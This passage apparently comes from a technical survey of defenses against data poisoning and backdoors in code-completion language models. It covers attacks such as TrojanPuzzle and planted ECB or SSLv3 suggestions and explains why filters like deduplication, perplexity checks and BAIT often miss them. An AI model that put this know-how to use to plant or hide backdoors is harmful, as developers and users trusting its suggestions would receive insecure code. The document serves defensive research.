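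Classifiers have this problem too, but labels reduce it. An image backdoor has to poison a noticeable share of one class, so the plausible range for ε within that class is fairly narrow. An attack with one target label also affects only one of several classes, so a defender can compare silhouette scores or cluster sizes across classes and look for an outlier. A pooled code corpus is a single group, so the defender has no other groups to compare it with.

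Instead of guessing ε, a defender could set the cutoff with known poison, as Schuster and colleagues did. But a defender who had the attacker's files could search the corpus for those files or the bait they contain. In practice, the defender would have to make substitutes, and a cutoff that works on them may fail on the attacker's files.

In the experiments above, a filter that worked on one attack could fail on another. On Pythia, a defender who tested spectral signatures with SSLv3 files would see 98% to 100% recall and have no reason to expect that the same filter catches only about 40% of files with the ECB bait. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, catching every poisoned sample meant discarding less than 4% of the data for one attack and 85% for another, although the researchers made both sets of files the same way.

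The easiest way to produce test poison is to copy a few files many times. A defender who did this would find that discarding 3% of the data removes about 80% of the poison. In the same study, removing the same share of the poisoned files without near-copies required discarding 86% of the data.

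## Checking whether the output fits the input

Spectral signatures and activation clustering score a file against a group, so a defender has to choose the group and guess how many files to remove. A label-consistency check requires neither because it compares each example's label with its own content. If an image labeled "bird" shows a plane, the defender can discard it without knowing how many others the attacker planted. To do the same with code, the defender needs something in each file that, like a label, could be wrong.

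### Finding images with the wrong label

A person can check labels by looking at the images, but checking 50,000 this way would take a long time. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, used a small classifier to choose which images to inspect first. They trained it on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned in the standard way. For each image they computed the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the classifier gives the image's label a low probability. An image of a plane that carries the backdoor trigger and the label "bird" should have a high loss, because the classifier recognizes a plane.

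About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random 300. That is a recall of only 20%, since there were 100 poisoned images in total. The standard attack works very well with about 75, so deleting those 20 would probably leave a working backdoor. But a reviewer who has seen several planes in the bird class, all with the same pattern in a corner, can then search the rest of the data for that pattern.

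A nearest-neighbor check replaces the reviewer with a program that turns each image into a vector, finds the closest training images and compares their labels. If an image is labeled "bird" but 45 of its 50 nearest neighbors are labeled "plane", the label is probably wrong. The vectors should come from a model without the backdoor, because a backdoored model may place the marked images close together, where their neighbors would share the same wrong label. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in exclusionary reclassification by using a model that had never trained on the suspect cluster.

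### Poisoned images with the right label

Turner and colleagues then asked whether an attacker needs wrong labels. They first marked only images that already belonged to the target class. This attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one of the ten classes, even when they poisoned a quarter of a class (1,250 images). The model could recognize a bird by its appearance, so training did little to make it learn the mark.

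In an attack called clean-label poisoning, researchers altered images slightly so that a model found them hard to classify but a person still agreed with the label. The model then relied on the attacker's mark. With 75 such images, 1.5% of a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a later version that poisons only 0.05% of the training set.

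Label checks are much less effective here. Turner and colleagues found that every altered image they inspected matched its label. Ranking images by their loss under a separate, clean classifier might still put the altered ones near the top, since the team designed them to be hard to classify, but a reviewer would see a correctly labeled bird and keep it. In the backdoored model, the poisoned images had about the same loss as clean ones or lower, because the mark made them easy to predict.

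The evidence on whether activations still reveal such images is mixed. *HaS-Nets* (2020) describes one kind as looking harmless but having a highly inconsistent internal representation. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), the attack's clean-label images produced no outlying spectral signature scores.

### What could be mislabeled in an encryption call

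In code completion, the nearest thing to a label is the next token. Suppose a function encrypts customer records with AES before saving them. It loads a key, creates the cipher and selects a mode. For the step that selects the mode, the training example consists of the code so far and the mode token, which is ECB in a planted file.

Since the file itself supplies the right answer, ECB can't be a wrong label here. The code is also valid. AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, and in ECB mode each encrypted block Cᵢ depends only on the key K and the original block Pᵢ:

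Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ).

In CBC mode, the program first combines each block with the previous encrypted one, starting from a random C₀:

Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁).

If the first and third blocks of a record are the same, C₁ and C₃ are the same in ECB mode. In CBC mode this happens only if C₀ and C₂ are equal, which has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸. The program decrypts its own records correctly in both modes, so a test that encrypts a record and reads it back passes in both.

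Whether ECB is the wrong choice depends on the data. If the program only encrypts a single random 16-byte key, no blocks repeat, and ECB reveals almost nothing. The line that selects ECB can be identical in a program where it is the wrong choice and one where it isn't, and the code that determines what gets encrypted may be in another file.

Honest programmers also write the insecure lines that attackers use as baits. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, searched 18,310 public repositories for three of their baits and found 504 uses of the first, 87 of the second and 7 of the third. The most common one calls a function that sends a file to a website's visitor. The call is dangerous if the visitor supplies the file name but harmless if the programmer hard-codes it.

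A label check is poorly suited to detecting these tokens. Schuster and colleagues' clean GPT-2 gave SSLv3 an average probability of 21.4%, which corresponds to a loss of −ln 0.214, or about 1.5. An unusual variable name with a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. Any large corpus contains many unusual names, so a reviewer working down from the highest loss would reach them long before the insecure option.

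A nearest-neighbor check would compare each security choice with the choices in similar programs and flag the uncommon ones. Where most programs use CBC, it would flag every use of ECB, whether or not an attacker planted it, just as a text search would. It could also miss planted files. If an attacker puts 800 of them in similar contexts, a planted file's closest neighbors may mostly be other planted files that also use ECB, and the check would not flag it.

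The clean-label experiments also help explain why poisoning code is so easy. Correctly labeled images were poor poison until their content was made ambiguous. The code before an encryption mode is already ambiguous because several modes could reasonably follow, so the model has to use whatever else in the file predicts the choice.

The remaining option is to check whether the code is secure. This requires a definition of secure code, and it doesn't distinguish attacks from honest mistakes, because those fail the check too. False positives do less harm here than with images, however. Discarding a clean picture of a bird loses a good example, but a developer who wants a model to suggest secure code may be glad to lose an honest use of ECB, even if not the rest of the file.

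### When no file contains the insecure line

A security check on the training data works only if the insecure code appears in that data. In Aghakhani and colleagues' TrojanPuzzle attack, no planted file contains the complete insecure line. The model learns a pattern for writing the line from these files, then fills in the missing part from code the user has already written. A reviewer who compares each input with its output therefore never sees the line that the model will later suggest.

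The team fine-tuned CodeGen models on Python files, 160 of them planted, and tested each model on 40 unseen prompts for each of four vulnerabilities. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the attacker's code, averaged over the four vulnerabilities and over models trained for one, two and three passes through the data. In the explicit attack, the planted files contained the whole insecure line.

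| Model | Training files | Explicit attack | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 80,000 | 41.88% | 20.42% |
| 350 million parameters | 160,000 | 36.25% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 80,000 | 35.42% | 18.54% |

Hiding part of the line cut the success rate by about half. The smaller model produced the insecure code for 3.75% of prompts on average before any poisoning, so the attack raised the rate about fivefold. A developer who sees only one suggestion would see the insecure code less often than the rates in the table, and Aghakhani and colleagues reported the best of three sampling settings for each figure.

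The planted files have other weaknesses. In these experiments, all 160 came from ten originals, so they were near-copies of one another. Spectral signatures detected this pattern in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest filtering out near-duplicates but doubt that this would stop an attacker for long. A defender who already suspects a particular insecure line can also search for the parts of it that remain visible. A defender without that suspicion has no complete line to find until the trained model generates it.

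### Searching a classifier for its target label

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced a way to inspect a trained classifier without its training data. For each label y, the defender looks for one small change that sends every clean image to y:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

Here p is a pattern and m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. An optimizer adjusts both to make the model give the label y to every changed image while keeping the mask as small as possible. Making a clean model label every image "bird" takes a large mask. In a backdoored model whose target label is "bird", a small patch in a corner may be enough, so the defender suspects any label whose mask is much smaller than the others.

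The method assumes a short list of possible outputs, because it runs one search per label and compares the results. It also assumes a trigger that the attacker can add to any input. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that such a search can't find a trigger that is a natural feature of the input. Schuster and colleagues used triggers of this kind, since an attacker can't add the choice of an encryption mode to an unrelated program.

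For a language model, the number of possible outputs is the larger obstacle. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seven-token target sentence in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷ such sequences, about 3.4 × 10³¹, and a defender would have to search for a trigger separately for each one. They also tried searching for the trigger and the target together, but the loss oscillated and the search found neither.

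More recent methods search for triggers in language models more efficiently, but they still need a target or something close to one. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) assumes a small set of clean prompts for every response an attacker might have chosen. It must also exclude words that naturally lead to the response, such as "magnificent" for a positive movie review. In code, a comment asking for compatibility with an old system might naturally lead to ECB. *CSO-LLM* (2026) searches for triggers using datasets of movie reviews and Yahoo questions, where the model chooses from a list of classes.

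*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) starts its search for the trigger with text the model has memorized. It reports that a backdoored model can often be made to reproduce whole poisoned training examples, which narrows the search. A code model might reproduce planted files in the same way, but someone would still have to recognize them among the ordinary files it has memorized.

### Watching for answers that don't change

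Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check inputs while a classifier is in use. They overlay other images on each incoming picture and record the predicted classes. An ordinary picture of a dog, blended with cars and ships, gets a variety of labels. A picture with the attacker's mark keeps getting the target label, because the mark survives the blending. They measure this with the entropy of the predictions,

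H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of predictions that go to class i. With ten classes, H ranges from 0 bits when every prediction is the same to 3.3 bits when they are evenly spread, and a low value is the warning sign.

A defender can run this check without knowing the target label, but it assumes that a clean model's answer depends on its input. That assumption often fails in code, because a good completion model should give a constant answer wherever there is a standard way to write something. In an invented example, a defender inserts unrelated code into a prompt in 20 different ways and asks the model for an encryption mode each time. A poisoned model suggests ECB 18 times and CBC twice, while a clean model suggests CBC 18 times and ECB twice. The entropy of the suggestions is 0.47 bits for both models, because entropy measures how constant the answer is, regardless of which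 answer it is.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues look for a similar sign in generated text. They found that a backdoored language model produces its target sequence with unusually high and consistent confidence, a pattern they call sequence lock. Detecting this pattern requires a sequence long enough to stand out. In code completion, the target may be a single token, such as an encryption mode, and code is full of single tokens that any model predicts with near certainty, like closing brackets.

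*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarizes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a 2025 defense that comes closer to the label check. The defender has the model reason before it answers and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a backdoor. This could expose a wrong answer to a question that has only one right answer. For the encryption function, however, a model can reason that the records need AES encryption and then write a call that uses AES in ECB mode. The reasoning and the code conflict only if the reasoning also covers the choice of mode.

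### Finding a target sentence without the trigger

BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, works without the trigger by using a side effect of next-token training. Poisoned examples train the model to write the target when the trigger is present, but they also teach it the order of the target's tokens. Given the first token of the target, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

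To scan a model with BAIT, a defender appends each token of the vocabulary in turn to 20 clean prompts and checks what the model would write next. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. After the first token of a backdoor's target, the model gives the same sequence a high probability whatever the prompt. BAIT scores a sequence by the average probability of its tokens, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) counts a score above 0.9 as a backdoor. A vocabulary of 32,000 gives 640,000 starting combinations of prompt and token, which is feasible.

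Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models with six kinds of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods they adapted to language models. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. BAIT also came first in a language-model round of TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition.

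The main assumption is that the target is one sequence that appears word for word across prompts, though it needn't be on a list. One of the composite attacks in the TrojAI report used target texts of 5 to 20 words, but "suggest weaker cryptography" is a goal without a fixed text. It covers ECB, SSLv3 and any of the 999 iteration counts below 1,000. If the bait is a single token, the method also has nothing left to predict once the defender has supplied it, and the code that follows is the same ordinary code that follows any other mode.

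### Testing target inversion on code models

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on 84 code models of about 7 billion parameters. They had poisoned the models with insecure web templates, disabled certificate checks or servers open to every network. They gave BAIT the correct first token of each target, which a real defender wouldn't have. It recovered the insecure code in 36 of the 84 models (42.9%), stopped early in 24, and recovered the wrong code in the other 24.

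BAIT missed poisoned models partly because it compares exact tokens, while these models wrote the same insecure structure with different file and variable names. It also wrongly flagged 19 of the 27 clean models, about 70%, because code follows regular patterns. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may write the twelve month names for every prompt, which BAIT treats as a memorized target.

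The team's own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated code. It also starts from every token in a vocabulary and 20 clean prompts, but it replaces names, constants and arguments in the output with placeholders before grouping the results. If one structure dominates, a language model checks it for a vulnerability that the defender named in advance. The next table compares CodeScan with BAIT, BAIT plus the same security analyzer, and the analyzer alone. The F1 scores are averages over the three vulnerabilities, and a detection counted only if the recovered code contained the right vulnerability.

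| Method | F1 on poisoned models | Clean models flagged | Average scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.17 | 70% | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT plus security analyzer | 0.31 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| Security analyzer alone | 0.96 | 11% | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.98 | 7% | 1.0 hours |

The analyzer removed BAIT's false alarms but couldn't recover the targets that BAIT had missed. On its own, it did almost as well as CodeScan, which suggests that the security judgment accounts for most of CodeScan's performance and the structural comparison mostly saves time. This comparison somewhat favors the analyzer, because Yan and colleagues gave every method except CodeScan the correct first token if the six-hour limit ran out.

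CodeScan handled TrojanPuzzle fairly well. Given the first token, it recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models, and the two failures came mainly from TrojanPuzzle, whose missing part does not appear in clean prompts. Another test used one model trained on three differently structured versions of the same vulnerability. CodeScan found two and missed the third, which the model rarely suggested.

CodeScan could plausibly find weak encryption if the defender named it and supplied prompts that lead up to an encryption call, but its tests covered five other kinds of vulnerability. It could also report an unpoisoned model as poisoned, because a model that learned ECB from honest but careless programmers could produce the same dominant structure. The scanner also doesn't show which training files caused the behavior. A defender who recovers the line can search the corpus for it, but under TrojanPuzzle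 that search might return no planted files.

Some attackers' goals involve no vulnerability. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a code model so that it suggests the company's libraries over a competitor's. The suggested code would be valid and might be secure, so a security analyzer would have nothing to flag. A defender could find the preference only by thinking to test for it.

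## Methods that do not need a label

A target label gives a defender a group to search and a way to recognize a wrong answer. Defenses that don't use a label assume instead that the defender has code known to be clean, that planted files resemble each other, that triggers look odd, or that a second model lacks the backdoor. Such a method can stop insecure completions only if its assumption holds for them. Many published tests can't show whether it does because they used class labels or a fixed output.

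### Trusted clean code

Fine-pruning repairs a trained model without identifying any poisoned files. It assumes that a backdoor relies on network units that clean inputs rarely activate. The defender runs clean data through the model, sets the least active units to zero, and trains the model further on clean data to recover lost accuracy. The method also applies to model poisoning, which corpus filters miss.

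Schuster and colleagues took the models from their data poisoning attacks, pruned 80% of the units in the last layer, and retrained the models on clean code. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the bait was the top suggestion and, after the slash, the percentage in which it was among the top five.

| Model and attack | Clean model | Poisoned | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untargeted ECB | 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 93.6 |
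| GPT-2, untargeted SSLv3 | 2.2 / 91.2 | 90.5 / 100.0 | 0.1 / 61.5 |
| Pythia, untargeted SSLv3 | 0.0 / 4.2 | 39.5 / 93.4 | 7.3 / 69.9 |
| Pythia, targeted SSLv3, inside the target | 0.0 / 3.3 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 33.3 / 70.6 |

After repair, GPT-2 almost never ranked the baits first. It often still ranked them in the top five, but the clean GPT-2 did so even more often, so this is not evidence that the backdoor survived. The backdoor partly survived in Pythia, where the repaired models ranked SSLv3 in the top five in about 70% of cases, compared with about 4% for the clean model.

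The repair also reduced top-five accuracy on the benchmark of ordinary completions, by up to 2.5 points for GPT-2 and 7.1 points for Pythia according to the paper's table (its text gives 2.3 and 6.9). Schuster and colleagues consider this a significant loss for a completion model, and it is much larger than the loss the attacks caused.

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* pruned far less and had better results. It recorded activations on 20,000 clean files, pruned the least active 4% or 8% of the neurons in the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, and fine-tuned the model on 3 GB of clean Python code. The next table gives the percentage of completions that were insecure. The first two attacks follow the TrojanPuzzle design, and the other four hide part of the insecure line in a different way.

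| Attack | Triggered, no repair | Triggered, 4% pruned | Triggered, 8% pruned | Untriggered, 8% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanPuzzle type, unsafe file sending | 66 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| TrojanPuzzle type, too few iterations | 68 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Other type, unsafe file sending | 64 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Other type, ECB | 57 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Other type, no certificate checks | 17 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Other type, unsafe data loading | 41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

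After the repair, the trigger made almost no difference in five of the six attacks. The iteration-count backdoor partly survived, with insecure code in 11% of completions for triggered prompts and in none for untriggered prompts. Perplexity on ordinary code and scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, were as good as before.

This is the best result for any repair method tested on insecure completions, but it required a lot of trusted code. The repair used about 3 GB of clean code, as much as the original fine-tuning, which also included the poison. A defender with that much trusted code could train on it and ignore the suspect corpus. The study didn't test retraining without pruning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pruning. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors even without pruning.

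"Clean" in these experiments means free of planted files. Clean code may still contain programmers' mistakes, and fine-pruning can't be expected to remove a habit that the model also learns from that code. In the first row of the table, the repaired model suggested the unsafe function in 8% to 9% of completions, with or without the trigger.

### Repeated files

Removing near-copies is cheaper and doesn't require a model. One common technique breaks each file into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens. It then compares two files by their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either:

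J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A file of 1,000 tokens has 996 runs of five consecutive tokens. If two copies differ in three tokens that are far apart, 15 runs in each copy differ, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 981/1,011 ≈ 0.97. The defender keeps one file from each group of near-copies.

Removing near-copies from the training data would probably have stopped the main attacks in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*. Each attack planted 8,400 files made from 40 originals, so at most about 40 would have remained, roughly 0.01% of the training data. The attacks were already much weaker at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. The paper acknowledges that removing near-copies would mitigate them.

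Four of six attacks still worked without near-copies, and removing near-duplicates would not have stopped them. The planted files in those attacks had little in common beyond a relevant function. If two files of 1,300 tokens share one function of 300 tokens, their Jaccard similarity is only about 0.13. Legitimate files that contain the same borrowed function are just as similar, so lowering the threshold that far would delete a lot of ordinary code.

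The version without near-copies was also less precise, because more prompts without the trigger received at least one insecure suggestion. The researchers don't know whether the attacks became weaker because the near-copies were missing or because the new files combined functions that rarely appear together.

### A known victim

Against a targeted attack, a defender can also look for text typical of the victim. Schuster and colleagues suggest extracting this text from a company's or project's files and searching the training corpus for outside files that contain it. They expect this to work because the text is distinctive. They tested more than 200 repositories. When comments counted, at most three pieces of text covered over half of the files in 60% of repositories. In almost every case, fewer than 1% of 1,000 randomly chosen outside files contained any of the text.

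They didn't test the search as a defense. It suits a company that trains a completion model for its own developers, because the company knows who the victim would be. The developer of a public model would have to run it for every possible victim, including companies whose code is private. An untargeted attack contains no text tied to a particular victim, so the search can't find it.

### Unnatural code

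Many backdoor triggers look out of place. *ONION*, a 2021 defense for ordinary text, deletes each word of a sentence in turn and flags the word if the rest becomes easier to predict. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to code in a tool called KillBadCode.

KillBadCode trains a simple language model, which predicts each token from the previous three, on a small set of clean code. It then deletes each token of every training example in turn. If e is the cross-entropy of the whole example and e₋ₜ the cross-entropy without token t, the score of t is the sum over all its occurrences of

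max(0, e − e₋ₜ).

Deleting a single odd variable name may also make a file easier to predict, so the tool adds up each token's improvements over the whole dataset. It treats the tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every example that contains one.

Sun and colleagues tested the tool in 20 scenarios, combining five kinds of trigger with four tasks at a poisoning rate of 1%. It caught every poisoned example and removed 8.3% of the clean ones on average. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned, it would delete about 822 clean examples, so 89% of the deleted examples would be clean. The fastest scan took five minutes.

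The small model did better than large ones. In one test on defect detection, it wrongly removed 3.8% of the clean examples, while CodeBERT removed 65% and CodeLlama, a much larger code model, removed 93%. Sun and colleagues explain that large models use distant context to predict what comes next, so an inserted trigger changes their predictions less.

None of the four tasks was code completion. Three involved classifying or searching code, and in the fourth, code repair, every poisoned example had the same malicious program as its output. The filter looks for unusual triggers, but in an insecure-completion attack the trigger can be an ordinary encryption call. The filter might still catch the bait. If ECB is missing from the clean sample, it could score high enough for the filter to remove every file containing it, including unpoisoned ones. This would have the same effect as a text search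 for the bait, but the defender wouldn't need to know what the bait was.

The total also depends on how often a token occurs. With 800 planted files among 800,000, the total for ECB would be compared with totals for names that appear in tens of thousands of files. A name in 40,000 files has the same total as a planted token in 800 files if its average improvement is one fiftieth as large.

Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, look for inserted dead code line by line. Their formula for a line's score averages the perplexity of many versions of the file, each with another line removed, but it can be simplified. Let Pᵢ be the file's perplexity without line i. The method flags line i if

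Pᵢ < mean(P) − 1.5 × sd(P),

that is, if removing this line makes the file much more predictable than removing a typical line does.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the line-based method had an average F1 of 0.28, against 0.09 to 0.14 for versions of *ONION*. Flagging every example would score 0.10, so most of the *ONION* versions did no better. If the line-based method had caught every poisoned example, an F1 of 0.28 would mean that 84% of its flags were false. It was better at identifying the right lines within poisoned examples, with a precision of 0.85. Its F1 fell to 0.19 when triggers were optimized against it.

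A relative threshold causes many false alarms, because every file has some lines that stand out. If the Pᵢ values were independent and normally distributed, each line would have a 6.7% chance of being flagged. A clean snippet of 10 lines would then be flagged about half the time, and a clean file of 200 lines almost always. The snippets in the four test datasets averaged 8 to 27 lines, so the method would probably do worse on whole source files.

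*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* includes one of the few perplexity tests on insecure completions. The researchers ranked the training files by perplexity under a clean CodeGen model, expecting the poisoned files to look less natural. Discarding the 2% of files with the highest perplexity removed at most 3.2% of the poisoned files, and removing 80% of the poisoned files required discarding at least 48% of the data. Looking for a single surprising token next to a predictable one did no better.

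The length of the files explains much of this. If a planted file of 1,000 tokens contains two odd tokens, each with a loss 10 higher than normal, the average loss rises by 0.02 and the perplexity by 2%. Ordinary files differ from one another far more than that. On the researchers' clean test data, the median perplexity was 2.37 and the average 3.52, so some files must be several times harder to predict than others. Their planted files also contained randomized tokens. The plain ECB files planted by Schuster and colleagues don't, so they might be even harder to find this way.

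### Masking parts of the input

*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checks inputs while a model is in use. It hides each variable name and statement in turn, runs the model again and records how much the model's confidence in its original output changes. When the code contains a trigger, most of the change comes from the trigger, whereas in clean code many parts contribute a little. CodePurify scales the changes to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low when one part dominates. If the entropy is below a threshold, a second model replaces the dominant part with ordinary code.

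The method lowered the average attack success rate from 99–100% to 2–44%, depending on the task and model. The rates were lowest in program repair, at 2.4% for CodeBERT and 2.6% for CodeT5. Ordinary performance fell by at most 1.5 points.

Program repair is a generative task, but every successful attack there produced the same faulty program. Mu and colleagues average the model's confidence over all tokens of a generated output. When the attacker chooses the whole output in advance, hiding the trigger lowers the confidence in most of those tokens. In an insecure completion of 40 tokens, hiding the trigger might lower the confidence only in the token ECB, by 0.8, which changes the average by just 0.02.

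Measuring the change only at the security choice would avoid this dilution, but in an untargeted attack the trigger is the encryption call itself. A clean model also needs that call to predict an encryption mode, so hiding it would cause a large change in both the clean and the backdoored model. The method also requires a lot of computation for an editor, because it runs the model once for every name and statement. A prompt with 100 names and 200 statements would need 300 extra runs before the first suggestion.

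### A second model

A defender can also compare two models during generation. *CleanGen* (2024) compares the main model with a reference model, which may be smaller and less capable. At each step, CleanGen divides the probability the main model gives its chosen token by the probability the reference model gives the same token. If the ratio is very high, it uses the reference model's token instead.

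The defense reduced the success of five attacks on language models and preserved the models' helpfulness on MT-Bench, a test of chat conversations. This held for every reference model tried, even when a different attacker had backdoored it. MT-Bench doesn't measure whether code completions remain good.

The ratio is very high for any fixed malicious output that a clean model would almost never write, and lower for an insecure option that is often among a clean model's candidates. We can estimate how much lower from the confidence figures that Schuster and colleagues report for untargeted data poisoning, using the clean version of each model as the reference. These ratios come from averages, so individual prompts may differ.

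| Model | Bait | Clean model's confidence | Poisoned model's confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 7.8% | 88.2% | 11 |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 21.4% | 60.9% | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 | Too few iterations | 8.0% | 24.5% | 3.1 |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | below 0.05% | 36.9% | above 700 |

The comparison should easily expose SSLv3 on Pythia, whose clean version rarely gave it much probability. On GPT-2, the clean model's average confidence in SSLv3 was 0.214, so at that confidence the ratio could not exceed 1/0.214 ≈ 4.7, even if the poisoned model gave it a probability of 1. Ordinary completions can have higher ratios. For example, the main model might give a project's own function name a probability of 90% because it appears earlier in the file, while a weaker reference model gives it 1%, for a ratio of 90. A threshold low enough to catch SSLv3 on GPT-2 would therefore cause many good suggestions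 to be replaced with the weaker model's.

The method also assumes that the reference model doesn't have the same backdoor. That is harder to guarantee for code than for chat, because many model developers collect training data from the same public repositories. An attacker who publishes files on GitHub may poison both models.

Confidence alone, the signal behind sequence lock, is a poor substitute for a second model. In the table, the poisoned GPT-2's average confidence in low iteration counts was only 24.5%, although they were its top suggestion 77.4% of the time.

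Research on models that write vulnerable code now includes hardware. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defense that acts while a model writes Verilog, a language for designing chips, whose vulnerabilities are hard to patch. For software, the most direct test is still the scanner by Yan and colleagues, which requires the defender to name the vulnerability.

### A detector trained on known poison

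A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to recognize one property of the input. A defender can train one to recognize poison without a target label, because the training labels, "poisoned" and "clean", describe the files. But the defender needs some poisoned files to train on.

*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) presents a detector built on the same principle. The detector combines vectors from three models, including CodeBERT, and learns to recognize code in which an attacker has changed names or added unused statements to mislead a code model. It classified 93.5% of samples correctly across four methods of altering code, while *ONION* scored between 89% and 91%.

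The detector was tested on poison it had not seen in training, with each of four poisoning methods left out in turn. Accuracy was 92.5% to 95.1% on three of the methods but only 60.9% on the fourth. The three may be similar enough that a detector trained on two of them can recognize the third.

The detector has not been tested on insecure completions, and a file that selects ECB need not have altered names or unused statements. A defender could train a probe on planted ECB files, but it might only learn to recognize ECB. Even an accurate probe would flag too many clean files in a large corpus. With a 5% false positive rate, it would flag about 40,000 clean files in a corpus of 800,000, or 50 for each planted file if 800 were planted.

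### Why every method needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can detect backdoors without some assumption about the data, because without information about how the training data are structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose that 800 files in a code corpus import the same module and then choose ECB. An attacker may have planted them, or 800 honest programmers may have followed the same bad tutorial and written exactly the same files. The corpus S is identical in both cases, so a detector D that takes only the corpus as input returns the same answer, D(S), and is wrong in one of them. A larger model or more computing power can't help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

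The image filters avoid this problem by assuming that poisoned images stand out from the rest of their class or have a label that contradicts their content. Both assumptions are often reasonable for images with a mark and a false label.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Roughly, a feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's predictions on examples with that feature. They derive a detection algorithm with guarantees under this assumption and report that it works in practice on image classifiers.

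The assumption is less plausible for code. For example, every program that uses a hypothetical small library might call the same setup function after importing it. A model could learn this convention from few examples, so the convention might be as strong a feature as a planted preference for ECB. A planted preference for SSLv3 would probably be a weaker feature on GPT-2, because the clean model already gave SSLv3 a high probability.

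Unpoisoned code models show behavior that resembles a backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studied such natural backdoors and tried to remove them with defenses designed for planted ones. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for two models that detect defects in code.

| Defense | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 68.1 |
| Activation clustering | 11.9 | 28.7 |
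| KillBadCode | 4.3 | 62.5 |
| Modified training loss | 11.6 | 68.4 |
| CodePurify | 4.6 | 29.1 |
| Unlearning | 5.7 | 1.2 |

KillBadCode hardly helped UniXcoder, probably because it works by deleting inserted tokens, and a natural backdoor doesn't come from inserted tokens. Activation clustering and CodePurify reduced the rate by more than half, and unlearning, which trains the unwanted association out of the model, nearly eliminated it. Defect detection is a classification task, so these figures don't show how the defenses would do on completions, but they suggest that a defense can sometimes weaken a harmful association regardless of where it came from.

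The argument by Khaddaj and colleagues applies only to detectors that use the training data alone, but a defender may also know who published a file and when. If 800 similar files appeared within a week from new accounts, that would be evidence of poisoning that no analysis of the code could provide. A repository's popularity is much weaker evidence, because Schuster and colleagues found that 600 GitHub stars were enough to put a repository among the 5,000 most popular in Python, and that online services claimed to sell stars.

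A developer who only wants secure suggestions can also remove every use of ECB without determining which ones were planted. That doesn't help when an attacker uses sound code to promote one company's library, because the defender would need to know why people published the files to tell manipulation from ordinary popularity.
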